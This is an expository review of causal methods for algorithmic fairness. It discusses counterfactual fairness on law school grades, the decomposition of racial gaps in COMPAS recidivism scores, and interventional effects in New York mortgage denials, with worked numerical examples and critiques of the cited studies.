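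Zhang and colleagues conclude that oximetry has little influence on whether doctors ventilate a patient, perhaps because doctors also consider other signs. They conclude that it has more influence on how long ventilation lasts. Their checks support treating the effects on the ventilation rate as close to zero. In simulated data modelled on the two databases, where the true effects were 0 and 0.1 percentage points, the average errors of their preferred method were 0.3 and 0.4 points, similar in size to the effects in the table. They found that ignoring W could exaggerate the disparity or reverse its direction.

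The effects on duration are harder to interpret. Because V includes the arterial measurement, the estimate combines the device's error with real differences in blood oxygen. The formula also fails if an unmeasured factor influences both V and W, as an unrecorded lung disease easily could. The analysis includes only patients with an arterial measurement, and doctors may be less likely to order one when the oximeter reading looks reassuring. If so, the data omit some of the patients the error affected most.

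## Law school grades and the counterfactual definition of fairness

A hospital can measure illness instead of cost, but some institutions have no record they can assume is unaffected by race or sex. A US law school might want to predict applicants' first-year grades from their college grades and their scores on the LSAT, an entrance exam. Kusner and colleagues believed that social factors had biased all three records, including the first-year grades a model would learn from. They proposed counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person receive the same prediction they would have received if they had belonged to a different group.

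### The definition and its three steps

Let X stand for everything recorded about a person except the protected attribute, and let Ŷ(a) be the prediction the person would get if A were set to *a*. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every possible prediction *y* and every other group *a′*,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides describe the same person, who belongs to group *a* and has the features *x*, and differ only in the hypothetical group. Kusner and colleagues chose a condition on individuals because opposite injustices can cancel out in an average. If a rule strongly favoured half of the applicants because of their race and strongly penalized the other half, the average effect of race could be zero.

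Computing the right-hand side takes three steps. Suppose test scores follow the invented equation X = 155 − 5A + U, where U, which averages zero, represents everything about the applicant that group membership does not influence. The average score is then 155 in group 0 and 150 in group 1. One applicant from group 1 scored 152.

1. *Abduction*: infer the background variables from the record. Here U = 152 − 150 = 2.
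2. *Action*: set A to the other value, 0.
3. *Prediction*: recompute everything that depends on A, keeping U. The score becomes 155 + 2 = 157.

If the school predicts grades by dividing the score by 50, this applicant gets a predicted grade of 3.04 but would have got 3.14 in group 0, so the rule is unfair. The rule 3 + U/50 predicts 3.04 in either group, because it treats a 152 in a group averaging 150 the same as a 157 in a group averaging 155.

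The school needs to know an applicant's group to calculate U, whereas unawareness would leave the group out. Of two applicants who both scored 152, the one in group 1 gets a prediction of 3.04 and the one in group 0 gets 2.94. In many models the record does not determine U exactly, so abduction yields a range of possible values with probabilities. This is why the definition compares probabilities rather than single predictions.

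### Variables that the attribute does not influence

A descendant of the protected attribute is any variable that can be reached from it by following the arrows. In the lender's diagram, savings are a descendant of group membership, but age is not. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only non-descendants. Changing the attribute doesn't change these variables, so the prediction stays the same.

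The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the red car example, the fair predictor X − A uses car preference (X), a descendant of race (A), but subtracting A cancels race's influence and leaves only aggressiveness. The condition also permits some surprising inputs, such as the race of a person's mother, which influences the person's race and not the reverse. Kusner and colleagues respond that a developer who finds this wrong should add the mother's race to the protected attributes.

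They describe three ways to build a fair predictor, which need increasingly strong assumptions.

- *Level 1* uses only recorded non-descendants. The developer must know which variables the attribute influences, but needs no equations. Often few or no suitable variables exist.
- *Level 2* adds unrecorded background variables, such as a student's knowledge, and estimates them from the record. The developer must specify how these variables and the attribute together produce the recorded features, allowing for chance.
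- *Level 3* gives each feature an exact equation, usually a part explained by the attribute plus a remainder. The remainders, or residuals, become the model's inputs.

### The experiment with 21,790 law students

Kusner and colleagues tested these ideas on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They used 80% of the records to fit the models and 20% to test them. They could not use Level 1 because they regarded every recorded feature as influenced by race and sex.

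The Level 2 model in "Counterfactual Fairness" assumes that knowledge, race and sex each influence college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. It also assumes that knowledge follows the same bell curve for every race and both sexes. A program estimates which levels of knowledge would best account for each student's record, given their race and sex, and the school predicts first-year grades from that estimate alone.

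The Level 3 model is simpler. Separate regressions predict college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex. The residuals are the differences between each student's actual and predicted values, like the 2 points in the invented example. A final regression predicts first-year grades from these residuals.

The root mean squared error was 0.873 for a model with all features, 0.894 for an unaware model without race and sex, 0.929 for the knowledge model and 0.918 for the residual model. The last two are the fair models, and their errors were 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, since the most accurate predictor of university grades in the earlier example was counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues do not report the error of predicting the same grade for everyone, so these figures do not show how much useful information the fair models kept.

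"Counterfactual Fairness" measured unfairness by assuming the Level 2 model was true and using it to simulate students' records with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted link between sex and the two earlier scores was weak.

### What a residual assumes about the gap

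Treating a score of 152 as 157 is correct only if group membership caused the whole 5-point gap. Suppose 2 of the 5 points exist because more members of group 1 grew up in a region with weaker schools, but group membership did not cause them to live there. Those 2 points are a spurious effect, so the applicant would have scored 155 in group 0.

The calculation also assumes that membership lowers everyone's score by the same amount. If it lowers scores by ten points for half of group 1 and has no effect on the other half, the average gap is still 5, but an applicant with 152 would have scored either 162 or 152. The knowledge model has a similar problem because it assumes that knowledge is distributed equally across groups, and so attributes every average difference in scores to the effect of race or sex on the scores themselves. If poor schooling has left one group knowing less, the estimated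 variable is closer to what students would have known under equal conditions than to what they know now.

Selection can make a gap between groups disappear from the data. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic in which a severe disability halves the time people can study. Those who still apply to law school are probably exceptional. Their scores may average the same as other applicants' scores, and a residual model would then make no correction and rate them as ordinary applicants.

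Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, replies that a developer can build in the assumption that nobody would have scored lower without the disability. A disabled applicant's prediction is then at least as high as that of a non-disabled applicant with the same score. This defends the definition, but the developer needs knowledge about the disability to set the size of the correction, because the applicants' average scores do not reveal it.

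### Fair predictions and later grades

A counterfactually fair prediction is designed to differ from the grade a student is likely to get. Silva acknowledges the resulting objection that a school may not help students by admitting them to a course where the same disadvantages continue. Silva answers that institutions could bear more of the risk, for example by making it easy to transfer to a programme that suits the student better. A later section on college admissions covers the burdens that such fairness rules place on schools and applicants.

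*Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (Zuo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) shows that equal predictions need not lead to equal results. In one example, a person's outcome is U₁ + U₂ + A, where A is −1 or 1 depending on the person's group, and the prediction U₁ + U₂ is counterfactually fair. People respond to the prediction by raising U₁ and U₂ by 1 each. Everyone's outcome improves by 2, but the same person would still do 2 points better with A = 1 than with A = −1. Zuo and colleagues therefore propose applying the counterfactual test to outcomes after people have responded.

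### Later methods on the same data

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) and *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (Kim and Kim, 2025) repeat the comparison. The table gives the errors of the regression models.

| Model | Kusner and colleagues | Rosenblatt and Witter | Kim and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
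| All features | 0.873 | 0.881 | 0.85 |
| Unaware | 0.894 | 0.933 | 0.86 |
| Knowledge (Level 2) | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.90 |
| Residuals (Level 3) | 0.918 | 0.908 | not tested |

The full model is always the most accurate and the knowledge model the least, but the unaware model's position between them varies. Kim and Kim also measured the distance between the groups' predictions, which fell from 1.03 with all features to 0.47 for the unaware model and 0.13 for the knowledge model. This measure compares different people in different groups, so it does not directly test whether an individual's prediction would have changed if that person had belonged to a different group.

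*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that corrects an existing model's predictions without retraining it. The method sorts students into bands of similar estimated ability and, within each band, ranks each student among members of the same group. It then averages the predictions that students with the same rank receive in each group, weighted by group size. For example, if two groups are equally large and the students at the 70th percentile of a band have predicted grades of 2.8 in one group and 3.2 in the other, both students get 3.0.

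They compared this method with the knowledge model and with a method that equalizes the groups' overall predictions without considering ability. They estimated ability in two ways, with Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model and with a neural network that compresses each record into hidden variables. In the table, a value of 1 matches the original, uncorrected model. Unfairness is the remaining difference in predictions between Black and white students of equal estimated ability.

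| Method | Error (Level 2 ability) | Unfairness (Level 2 ability) | Error (network ability) | Unfairness (network ability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge model | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 1.003 | 0.4 |
| Overall equalization | 1.052 | 0.088 | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| New method | 1.054 | 0.009 | 1.002 | 0.2 |

With the Level 2 estimate, the new method removes about 99% of the measured unfairness and is more accurate than the knowledge model. With the network's estimate, it removes only 80%, while overall equalization makes the unfairness more than sixteen times as large. The result therefore depends heavily on how the developer estimates ability, and a poor estimate also makes the measurement of unfairness less reliable.

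In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) removed the need for the developer to supply a causal diagram. They generated about 1.5 million artificial causal models, each with a protected attribute, and drew two versions of the outcome from each, one with the attribute's influence and one without it. They then trained a neural network to predict the unbiased outcomes from the biased data. The network takes a new table of records, with the protected column marked, and makes its predictions in a single pass.

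On the law school data, race had an average effect of less than 0.01 on the predicted probabilities, and no student's prediction changed by more than 0.05 when race changed. Accuracy was close to that of a model without fairness constraints. But Robertson and colleagues calculated these effects with an assumed causal diagram, since the true one is unknown. The network also relies on two assumptions from the artificial data, that the attribute has two values and that it has no causes. In a test that violated the second assumption, the network behaved like an ordinary predictor and no longer removed the attribute's effect. It also handles only one attribute at a time, and its law school predictions were more strongly associated with sex than the unconstrained model's were.

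### Whether the definition reduces to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is "basically equivalent" to demographic parity, the much simpler requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every group. If they are right, a developer could do without causal models.

One half of the equivalence holds if the attribute shares no causes with other variables. The background variables then have the same distribution in every group, and so do any fair predictions based on them. Bhadane and colleagues prove this for Berkeley admissions, assuming no confounding. Since Berkeley admitted men at a higher rate than women, the basic definition would count its decisions as unfair, although most of the gap arose through applicants' choice of department. Kusner and colleagues consider this causal path acceptable and suggest a variant of their definition that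 covers only unfair paths.

With confounders, a counterfactually fair rule can still approve the two groups at different rates. For example, the hypothetical lender could approve everyone over forty. Group membership does not influence age, so the rule is counterfactually fair, yet it approves 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1.

The other half is more contentious. Rosenblatt and Witter prove that a developer can turn any predictor that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. They do this by declaring the prediction itself to be the background variable. Because the prediction has the same distribution in every group, it can pass as something the attribute A does not influence, and a rule that outputs it never changes when A does.

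Silva objects that a background variable must describe how the world produces people's features, and that renaming a prediction does not make it a background variable. In an example based on Silva's counterexample, test scores in two groups follow bell curves with averages of 155 and 150 and a standard deviation of 10. The school predicts grades from each applicant's distance from their group's average. These distances have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds.

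Whether the rule is counterfactually fair depends on how a person's score relates to the score they would have got in the other group. If the two are perfectly correlated, the applicant with 152 would have scored 157, which is again 2 points above average, and the rule is fair. If the correlation is 0.5, the other score would have been 156 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7. The applicant's distance from the average would probably have been different, so the rule is unfair. Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so the data fit either case equally well.

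Rosenblatt and Witter knew that a parity predictor can be unfair under a given causal model, and they limited their theorem to developers who can choose the model. The theorem is sound within that limit, but it shows only that a developer can find some model under which the predictor looks fair, which is no reason to believe that model. Their practical argument is stronger. Two simple methods that equalize the distributions of predictions had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, lower than the knowledge model's 0.936, and unlike the causal methods, they kept the original model's ranking of students within each group.

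In the causal model used by Generali Lince and colleagues, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people of equal ability, which is stricter than parity overall. They illustrate the difference with artificial data in which ability raises a feature in one group and lowers it in the other. Enforcing overall parity pairs the people with the highest feature values in each group, who are the most able in one group and the least able in the other. This removed the overall gap between the groups but left a quarter of the original unfairness between equally able people.

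### Whether a person could have been of another race

Every method above depends on what would have happened if a particular student had been of another race. The same idea appears in US employment law. According to Phenomenal World (2019), Judea Pearl supports his causal account of discrimination by citing a court that asked whether an employer would have made the same decision if the employee's race, and nothing else, had been different.

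Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this model of discrimination is wrong because it misunderstands what race is. This differs from the usual objection that nobody can change a person's race. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) explains that switching race while leaving all else unchanged treats race as skin type alone. On the opposing view, race is a position in a society, made up partly of the conditions that the model holds fixed.

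In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this reasoning to causal diagrams. They compare sex to religion, where certain beliefs and practices are part of belonging to the religion rather than effects of it. A diagram with separate arrows from sex to choice of department and from sex to career goals implies that someone could cut one arrow and leave sex and its other effects unchanged, a property called modularity. If a society's expectations about which subjects suit women are part of what being a woman means there, cutting the arrow to choice of department changes sex itself. By the same reasoning, if unequal schooling is part of what race is in the United States, the law school model cannot treat it as an effect of race.

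In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Smart offer principles for making the assumptions behind such counterfactuals explicit. Rosenblatt and Witter summarize Kasirzadeh and Smart's conclusion as a warning that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of social categories, because some categories may not allow the imagined change. Accepting only some causal paths does not avoid the problem, because, as a second essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out, these methods still switch race between white and black at the top of a diagram and follow the effects down.

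Kohler-Hausmann would instead judge discrimination by combining an account of the practices that make up a racial category with a moral theory of what is fair given those practices. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes a related proposal by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann to diagram what makes up a category instead of what it causes. These diagrams could inform debate about whether using LSAT scores is discriminatory, but they do not determine what grade a developer should predict for a student.

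Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" in a causal model is shorthand for a bundle of more specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. One intervention might change the name on an application, and another the neighbourhood where a child grows up. Silva adds that meaningful aspects of race can be causes even though race as a whole is complex. This answers the charge of meaninglessness if the developer specifies what is in the bundle, but the law school models leave it unspecified. Because these models remove the whole average gap between groups, the bundle must be large enough to account for all of that gap, including differences that began in childhood.

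Another reply replaces race with perceived race. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a signal of race, such as the name. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many people consider such studies a gold standard for detecting discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) write that researchers studying causal effects predominantly interpret race as perceived race, and commonly equate its effect with the legal concept of disparate treatment. The intervention is clear and feasible, but it mainly captures a direct effect. Changing the name on an application would not change the LSAT score in it, so the method misses the unequal conditions that shaped the score.

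In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) avoid having to imagine a person of another race. Loftus also co-wrote the original definition. Their *backtracking counterfactuals* keep a person's race and all causal mechanisms fixed, and vary the starting conditions to find which ones would have led to a different decision. In their example, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but hires minority members only if their qualifications are above average. If qualifications follow a standard bell curve, the minority members who could be hired average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while majority members average exactly 0. The difference measures how unequal their opportunities are.

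This approach needs a causal model, though not modularity, and the developer must decide which characteristics a person could have changed. Bynum and colleagues also point out that a qualification may partly measure access to resources. A law school that treated LSAT scores as the result of effort would therefore overlook the problem that Kusner and colleagues tried to solve.

### Equations that data cannot confirm

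Even someone who accepts race as a cause has to choose the equations of the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that these are generally unfalsifiable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Experiments would not settle the choice, because even if researchers could assign people to groups at random, they would see the distribution of scores in each group but never the same person's score in both.

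The choice matters most for exceptional students. In the example with a standard deviation of 10, if the correlation between a person's two scores is between 0 and 1, the applicant with 152 would have scored between 155 and 157 on average in the other group. An applicant from the same group with 170 would have scored between 155 and 175 on average.

Some assumptions can be tested against data. The law school models require knowledge or residuals to have the same distribution across race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter tested this and found no sign of a difference in knowledge (p = 0.95), but a clear difference in the LSAT residuals (p = 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). Subtracting group averages does not make the rest of the distributions match. The more accurate of the two fair models therefore relies on an assumption that these data contradict. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because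 a model can match every group's distribution and still be wrong about what would have happened to each student.

Developers can require approximate fairness under several plausible models at once, as Kusner and colleagues suggest, or calculate bounds, as in the ranges above. Silva favours more work on bounds. Level 1 avoids the equations, but in the law school data it leaves no variables to predict from.

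## Recidivism scores and the measurement of direct, indirect and spurious differences

An analyst can work out what one law student would have scored in another group only by using equations that no data can confirm. Splitting the average difference between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious parts requires less. An analyst can do this with ordinary records, a causal diagram and some further assumptions. Researchers often test this method on court records from Broward County, Florida.

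### The Broward County records

Courts in Broward County used COMPAS, a risk score sold by the company Northpointe, to judge how likely defendants were to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica analysed the scores in 2016. The records include each defendant's race, age, sex, juvenile offences, prior offences, current charge and COMPAS score, as well as any new arrest within two years.

Arrests depend on what police do as well as on what people do. Suppose that half the residents of each of two equally large neighbourhoods commit an offence in any two-year period, and that people who have offended before are no more likely to offend than anyone else. Police catch 20% of the offenders in one neighbourhood and 80% in the other, where they patrol more. They therefore arrest 10% of residents in the first and 40% in the second. Of all the people arrested in one period, 34% are arrested in the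 next, compared with 22% of everyone else. A prior arrest therefore predicts re-arrest, although it gives no information about who will reoffend.

Suppose that three quarters of group 1 but one quarter of group 0 live in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood. Police then arrest 32.5% of group 1 and 17.5% of group 0 in each period, although the groups offend equally often. Policing has created a gap between the groups in both the mediator (prior arrests) and the outcome (re-arrest), and prior arrests will predict re-arrest in a model trained on these records.

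### The standard fairness model

To divide the racial gap in re-arrest, Plečko and Bareinboim sort the variables into the roles of their template, the standard fairness model:

```
A <- - -> Z     race is associated with age and sex
A ------> W     race influences offence record and charge
A ------> Y     race influences re-arrest directly
W ------> Y     offence record and charge influence re-arrest
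Z ------> W     age and sex influence offence record and charge
Z ------> Y     age and sex influence re-arrest
```

Z and W can each contain several variables, and the analyst does not need to know how the variables within either set affect one another. The two-headed arrow is there because race is associated with age and sex in the Broward County records, and no recorded variable explains why.

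Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, showed why spurious association needs its own measure. In their example, a company hires only highly educated applicants, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers are hired far less often, but the gap is entirely spurious because education affects both religion and hiring. Religion itself has no effect on hiring, so measures of its direct, indirect and total causal effects are all zero.

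### The decomposition formula

Zhang and Bareinboim proved that the total variation always satisfies the following equation, whatever functions connect the variables:

TV₀₁(Y) = DE₀₁(Y | 0) − SE₁₀(Y) − IE₁₀(Y | 0)

The subscripts show the direction of each change, from group 0 to group 1 or back. The terms are:

DE₀₁(Y | 0) = P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0)

SE₁₀(Y) = P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1)

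IE₁₀(Y | 0) = P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0)

The direct and indirect terms are natural effects averaged over the people who are actually in group 0. Zhang and Bareinboim call all three terms counterfactual effects.

A hypothetical court shows how direct, indirect and spurious differences combine. Among its defendants, 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have a prior arrest. The same percentages are under 25, and within each group age is unrelated to prior arrests. The base chance of re-arrest is 20%. Being under 25 adds 10 percentage points, and a prior arrest adds 20 points in group 0 but 30 in group 1, because police watch people with a record more closely if they are in group 1. Changing these factors one at a time turns group 0's re-arrest rate into group 1's.

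| Whose ages | Effect of a prior arrest | Share with a prior arrest | Re-arrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 20 points | 40% | 32% |
| Group 0 | 30 points | 40% | 36% |
| Group 0 | 30 points | 60% | 42% |
| Group 1 | 30 points | 60% | 44% |

The direct effect is the rise from 32% to 36%, or 0.04. The formula takes the other two changes in reverse, so both are negative. The indirect effect is the fall from 42% to 36%, or −0.06, and the spurious effect is the fall from 44% to 42%, or −0.02. Subtracting both from the direct effect gives 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.12, the whole gap.

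The reverse transition is needed because an indirect effect changes the mediator but keeps the direct arrow at the starting group. Starting from group 0, a prior arrest would add only 20 points, so the indirect effect would be 0.04 and the parts would add up to only 0.10. The direct effect has already raised the 20 points to 30, so the effect of having more prior arrests must be measured at 30 points, which requires starting from group 1. Without such an interaction, as in the first lender example, the direction makes no difference.

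Zhang and Bareinboim also give a second version that changes the mediator before the direct arrow:

TV₀₁(Y) = SE₀₁(Y) + IE₀₁(Y | 1) − DE₁₀(Y | 1)

For the invented court, this gives 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.06. The total is the same, but the direct part rises from 0.04 to 0.06 and the indirect part falls from 0.06 to 0.04. Neither order is more correct, so Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the results of the two, which makes both parts 0.05 here.

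### Estimates for re-arrest

In lecture slides, Plečko and Bareinboim report an indirect effect of −5.7 ± 0.5 percentage points and a spurious effect of −4.0 ± 0.9 points for the Broward County data, with white defendants as group 0 and minority defendants as group 1. Both effects are for reverse transitions, so the negative signs mean that minority defendants have higher re-arrest rates. If minority defendants had the offence records and charges they would have had as white defendants, their re-arrest rate would be 5.7 points lower. The spurious effect comes from differences in age and sex.

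These figures do not fit exactly into either version of the formula, because the slides measure the reverse indirect effect among minority defendants, while the formula measures it among white defendants. The stated error of about half a point accounts only for the limited number of records, and a wrong causal diagram could cause a much larger error.

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) finds that most of the spurious effect comes from age. It compares white defendants' re-arrest rate with the rate that all defendants would have if everyone were white. The difference is −2.6 ± 0.4 points, of which age accounts for −2.2 and sex for −0.4. The difference is smaller in size than the 4.0 points partly because the paper compares white defendants with everyone, not only with minority defendants. The same change would reduce the spurious effect in the invented court from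 2 points to 1.

The slides also include the example of a judge who accepts differences due to age, prior offences and the charge, but not those due to sex or juvenile offences. The analyst must then divide the indirect effect among juvenile offences, prior offences and the charge by changing one mediator at a time. The result can depend on the order in which they are changed, for example if prosecutors bring more serious charges against people with a record. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order does not matter in a linear model whose mediators are independent of one another given the protected attribute and the confounders.

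### Comparing the score with re-arrest

The same formula can divide the gap in a risk score into direct, indirect and spurious parts, and comparing these with the parts for the outcome shows where the score departs from it. In *Mind the Gap*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2024) consider a score that uses the protected attribute, the confounders and the mediators and has the lowest possible squared error. They prove that, under the standard fairness model, each part of this score's gap equals the corresponding part for the outcome. A part that is larger for COMPAS than for re-arrest therefore means that COMPAS introduced unfairness along that path.

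As in the hiring test, a cut-off can widen the gap even if the score is ideal. The table gives the parts of the gap for the invented court in percentage points, using the first version of the formula. The court labels people high-risk if their score, calculated with group as an input, is at least 50%.

| Part of the gap | Re-arrest | Ideal score with group | High-risk label | Best score without group |
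|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| Indirect | 6 | 6 | 20 | 5.2 |
| Spurious | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Total | 12 | 12 | 44 | 7.4 |

Everyone in group 1 with a prior arrest reaches 50%, but in group 0 only those who are also under 25 do. Plecko and Bareinboim call the difference between a person's label and their score the *margin complement*, and also apply the formula to it. Here it adds 20 points to the direct part and 14 to the indirect part, and removes the 2 spurious points. An auditor can therefore tell which differences in the label come from the records and which come from the cut-off.

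In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) argue that the effect along an accepted path should be the same in the prediction as in the outcome, and that the effect along a rejected path should be zero. These requirements lead to demographic parity if every path is rejected and predictive parity if every path is accepted. A developer who looks only at the total gap can fail to meet both requirements. When Plečko and Bareinboim applied three methods for equalizing average predictions to the COMPAS data, the total gap shrank substantially, but its direct, indirect and spurious parts did not all disappear.

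The analysis above treats re-arrest as the correct standard. In the invented court, the 4-point direct effect exists only because police watch people in group 1 with a record more closely. Without that extra attention, the direct effect on re-arrest would be zero and the indirect effect 4 points. The ideal score still passes the comparison because it matches every part of the difference in re-arrest. The score without group has no direct effect, so it appears to understate the risk of group 1, although the absence of a direct effect is closer to how people behave. Part of the remaining indirect effect may also come from policing, if police attention produced some of the prior arrests.

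Similarly, if the indirect effect for COMPAS were smaller than the 5.7 points for re-arrest, the score might have corrected for biased arrests, or it might have understated a real difference in offending. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about offending that does not come from the police, such as victim surveys.

In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua propose using past human decisions as the baseline instead. They compare the total causal effect of a protected attribute on those decisions with its effect on an algorithm's predictions, to find out whether using the algorithm made discrimination worse. For a court, the baseline would be how judges decided before they had the score. Biased arrest data would not distort this baseline directly, but it could do so indirectly, because judges also see defendants' arrest records.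 An algorithm that is no worse than the judges may also still be unfair.

### Assumptions behind the estimates

Zhang and Bareinboim show how to calculate the terms of the formula from records under the standard fairness model. For example, the direct effect among people in group *a* is

DE₀₁(Y | a) = Σ [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, w, z) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, w, z)] P(w | A = 0, z) P(z | A = a)

The sum runs over all values of *w* and *z*. The analyst compares members of the two groups who have the same offence record, charge, age and sex, then averages the differences over the records typical of group 0. For the indirect effect, the analyst holds the outcome probabilities fixed and changes the distribution of the mediators. For the spurious effect, the analyst changes only the distribution of the confounders.

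These calculations are correct only if there are no unmeasured common causes, except any that link the protected attribute to the confounders. The two neighbourhoods at the start of this case violate this condition if the analyst does not know where people live. Neighbourhood influences both prior arrests and re-arrest, but a prior arrest has no effect on re-arrest. The whole 15-point gap is therefore direct, meaning that it does not pass through prior arrests. The formulas attribute only 13.8 points to the direct effect and 1.2 points to an indirect effect that does not exist. The error is small here, but the analyst cannot detect it from the records.

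Because Y(1, W(0)) combines two hypothetical worlds, calculating it requires the further assumption that, among people with the same confounders, a person's mediator value in one world gives no information about how that person would respond in the other. The standard fairness model guarantees this by assuming that the background causes of the mediators and the outcome are independent. No experiment could test the assumption directly.

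### Moving a variable between classes

The analyst must also sort the variables correctly into confounders and mediators. Suppose the analyst in the two-neighbourhood example obtains everyone's address. People who live in the same neighbourhood have the same chance of re-arrest, regardless of group or prior arrest, so the direct effect is zero. The 15 points count as an indirect difference if the analyst classifies neighbourhood as a mediator, and as a spurious difference if the analyst classifies it as a confounder.

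| Neighbourhood counted as | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Confounder | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Mediator | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The records are identical in the last two rows. Neighbourhood is a mediator if segregation determines where members of each group live, but it may be a confounder if the groups settled in different places for reasons unrelated to how anyone treated them.

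Even the role of age is open to dispute in arrest data. Race does not affect when someone was born, but if police start arresting members of one group at a younger age, race affects how old people are when they enter the records. Policing would then account for some of the 4.0 points that Plečko and Bareinboim call spurious.

Berarducci and colleagues show how much the choice of variables matters. They analysed the income gap between men and women twice, using the same US census data. In one analysis, they treated education as a confounder and working hours as a mediator, and found that about 16 points of a 19-point gap were a direct effect. In the other, they treated native country and a person's relationship to the rest of their household as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators. They found that 97% of a 17-point gap was spurious, almost all of it due to the relationship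 variable.

The two analyses use different variables, so reclassification alone does not explain the contrast. But the relationship categories include "husband" and "wife", which depend on a person's sex, so treating this variable as a confounder is hard to defend. Berarducci and colleagues' conclusion that the data show no substantial discrimination is therefore also hard to defend.

### Mortgage denials and confounders that race influences

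Counting neighbourhood as a mediator works if the analyst wants the combined effect of all mediators, but it does not show how much of the effect passes through any one of them. Rajamanickam wanted to know how much of the racial gap in mortgage denials passes through applicants' finances. Race can influence where people live and how much wealth they inherit. Both can affect applicants' finances and the lender's decision, so they can confound the relationship between the mediator and the outcome.

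Calculating the natural effects in this situation requires further assumptions, even if every variable is recorded. The calculation involves a Black applicant with the finances they would have had as a white applicant. Their actual neighbourhood affects how the lender treats them, while the neighbourhood they would have lived in as a white person affects those finances. We cannot observe how these two neighbourhoods are related for the same person, and different assumptions about this can lead to different answers.

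*Interventional effects* avoid the problem by replacing the person's own hypothetical finances with a random draw. M* is drawn at random from the finances of white applicants with the same background characteristics, and M₁ from those of Black applicants with the same characteristics.

Interventional direct effect = E(Y(1, M*)) − E(Y(0, M*))

Interventional indirect effect = E(Y(1, M₁)) − E(Y(1, M*))

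The direct effect compares Black and white applicants when both have the finances typical of white applicants. The indirect effect keeps race fixed and changes the finances from those typical of white applicants to those typical of Black applicants. Neither effect requires knowing what the same person's finances would be both as a white applicant and as a Black applicant.

Rajamanickam applied this to 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, of which 82,721 came from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders denied 17.0% of the Black applicants and 9.5% of the white applicants. The table gives the effects estimated from a sample of 30,000 applications.

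| Effect of race on denial | Percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 7.9 | not given |
| Interventional direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Interventional indirect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |

About 77% of the effect of race on mortgage denial passes through finances. Rajamanickam attributes 2.4 points to the ratio of debt to income, 1.6 to credit score, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The direct effect is much less certain because its interval almost reaches zero. An unmeasured factor could explain away the estimate if it were associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68, or a 68% higher probability of each.

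Rajamanickam incorrectly states that the method works even when the confounders of finances and denial are unmeasured. The proof assumes that giving people certain finances would produce the denial rate observed among people who already have those finances, which is true only if no unmeasured factor influences both finances and denial. The two neighbourhoods are a counterexample. They satisfy all of Rajamanickam's assumptions about how race relates to the other variables, but without addresses the method gives the same incorrect 13.8 and 1.2 points as before. With addresses, an analyst can adjust for neighbourhood and obtain the correct interventional effects of 15 and 0 points. The mortgage estimates are therefore reliable only if factors such as inherited wealth do not confound them.

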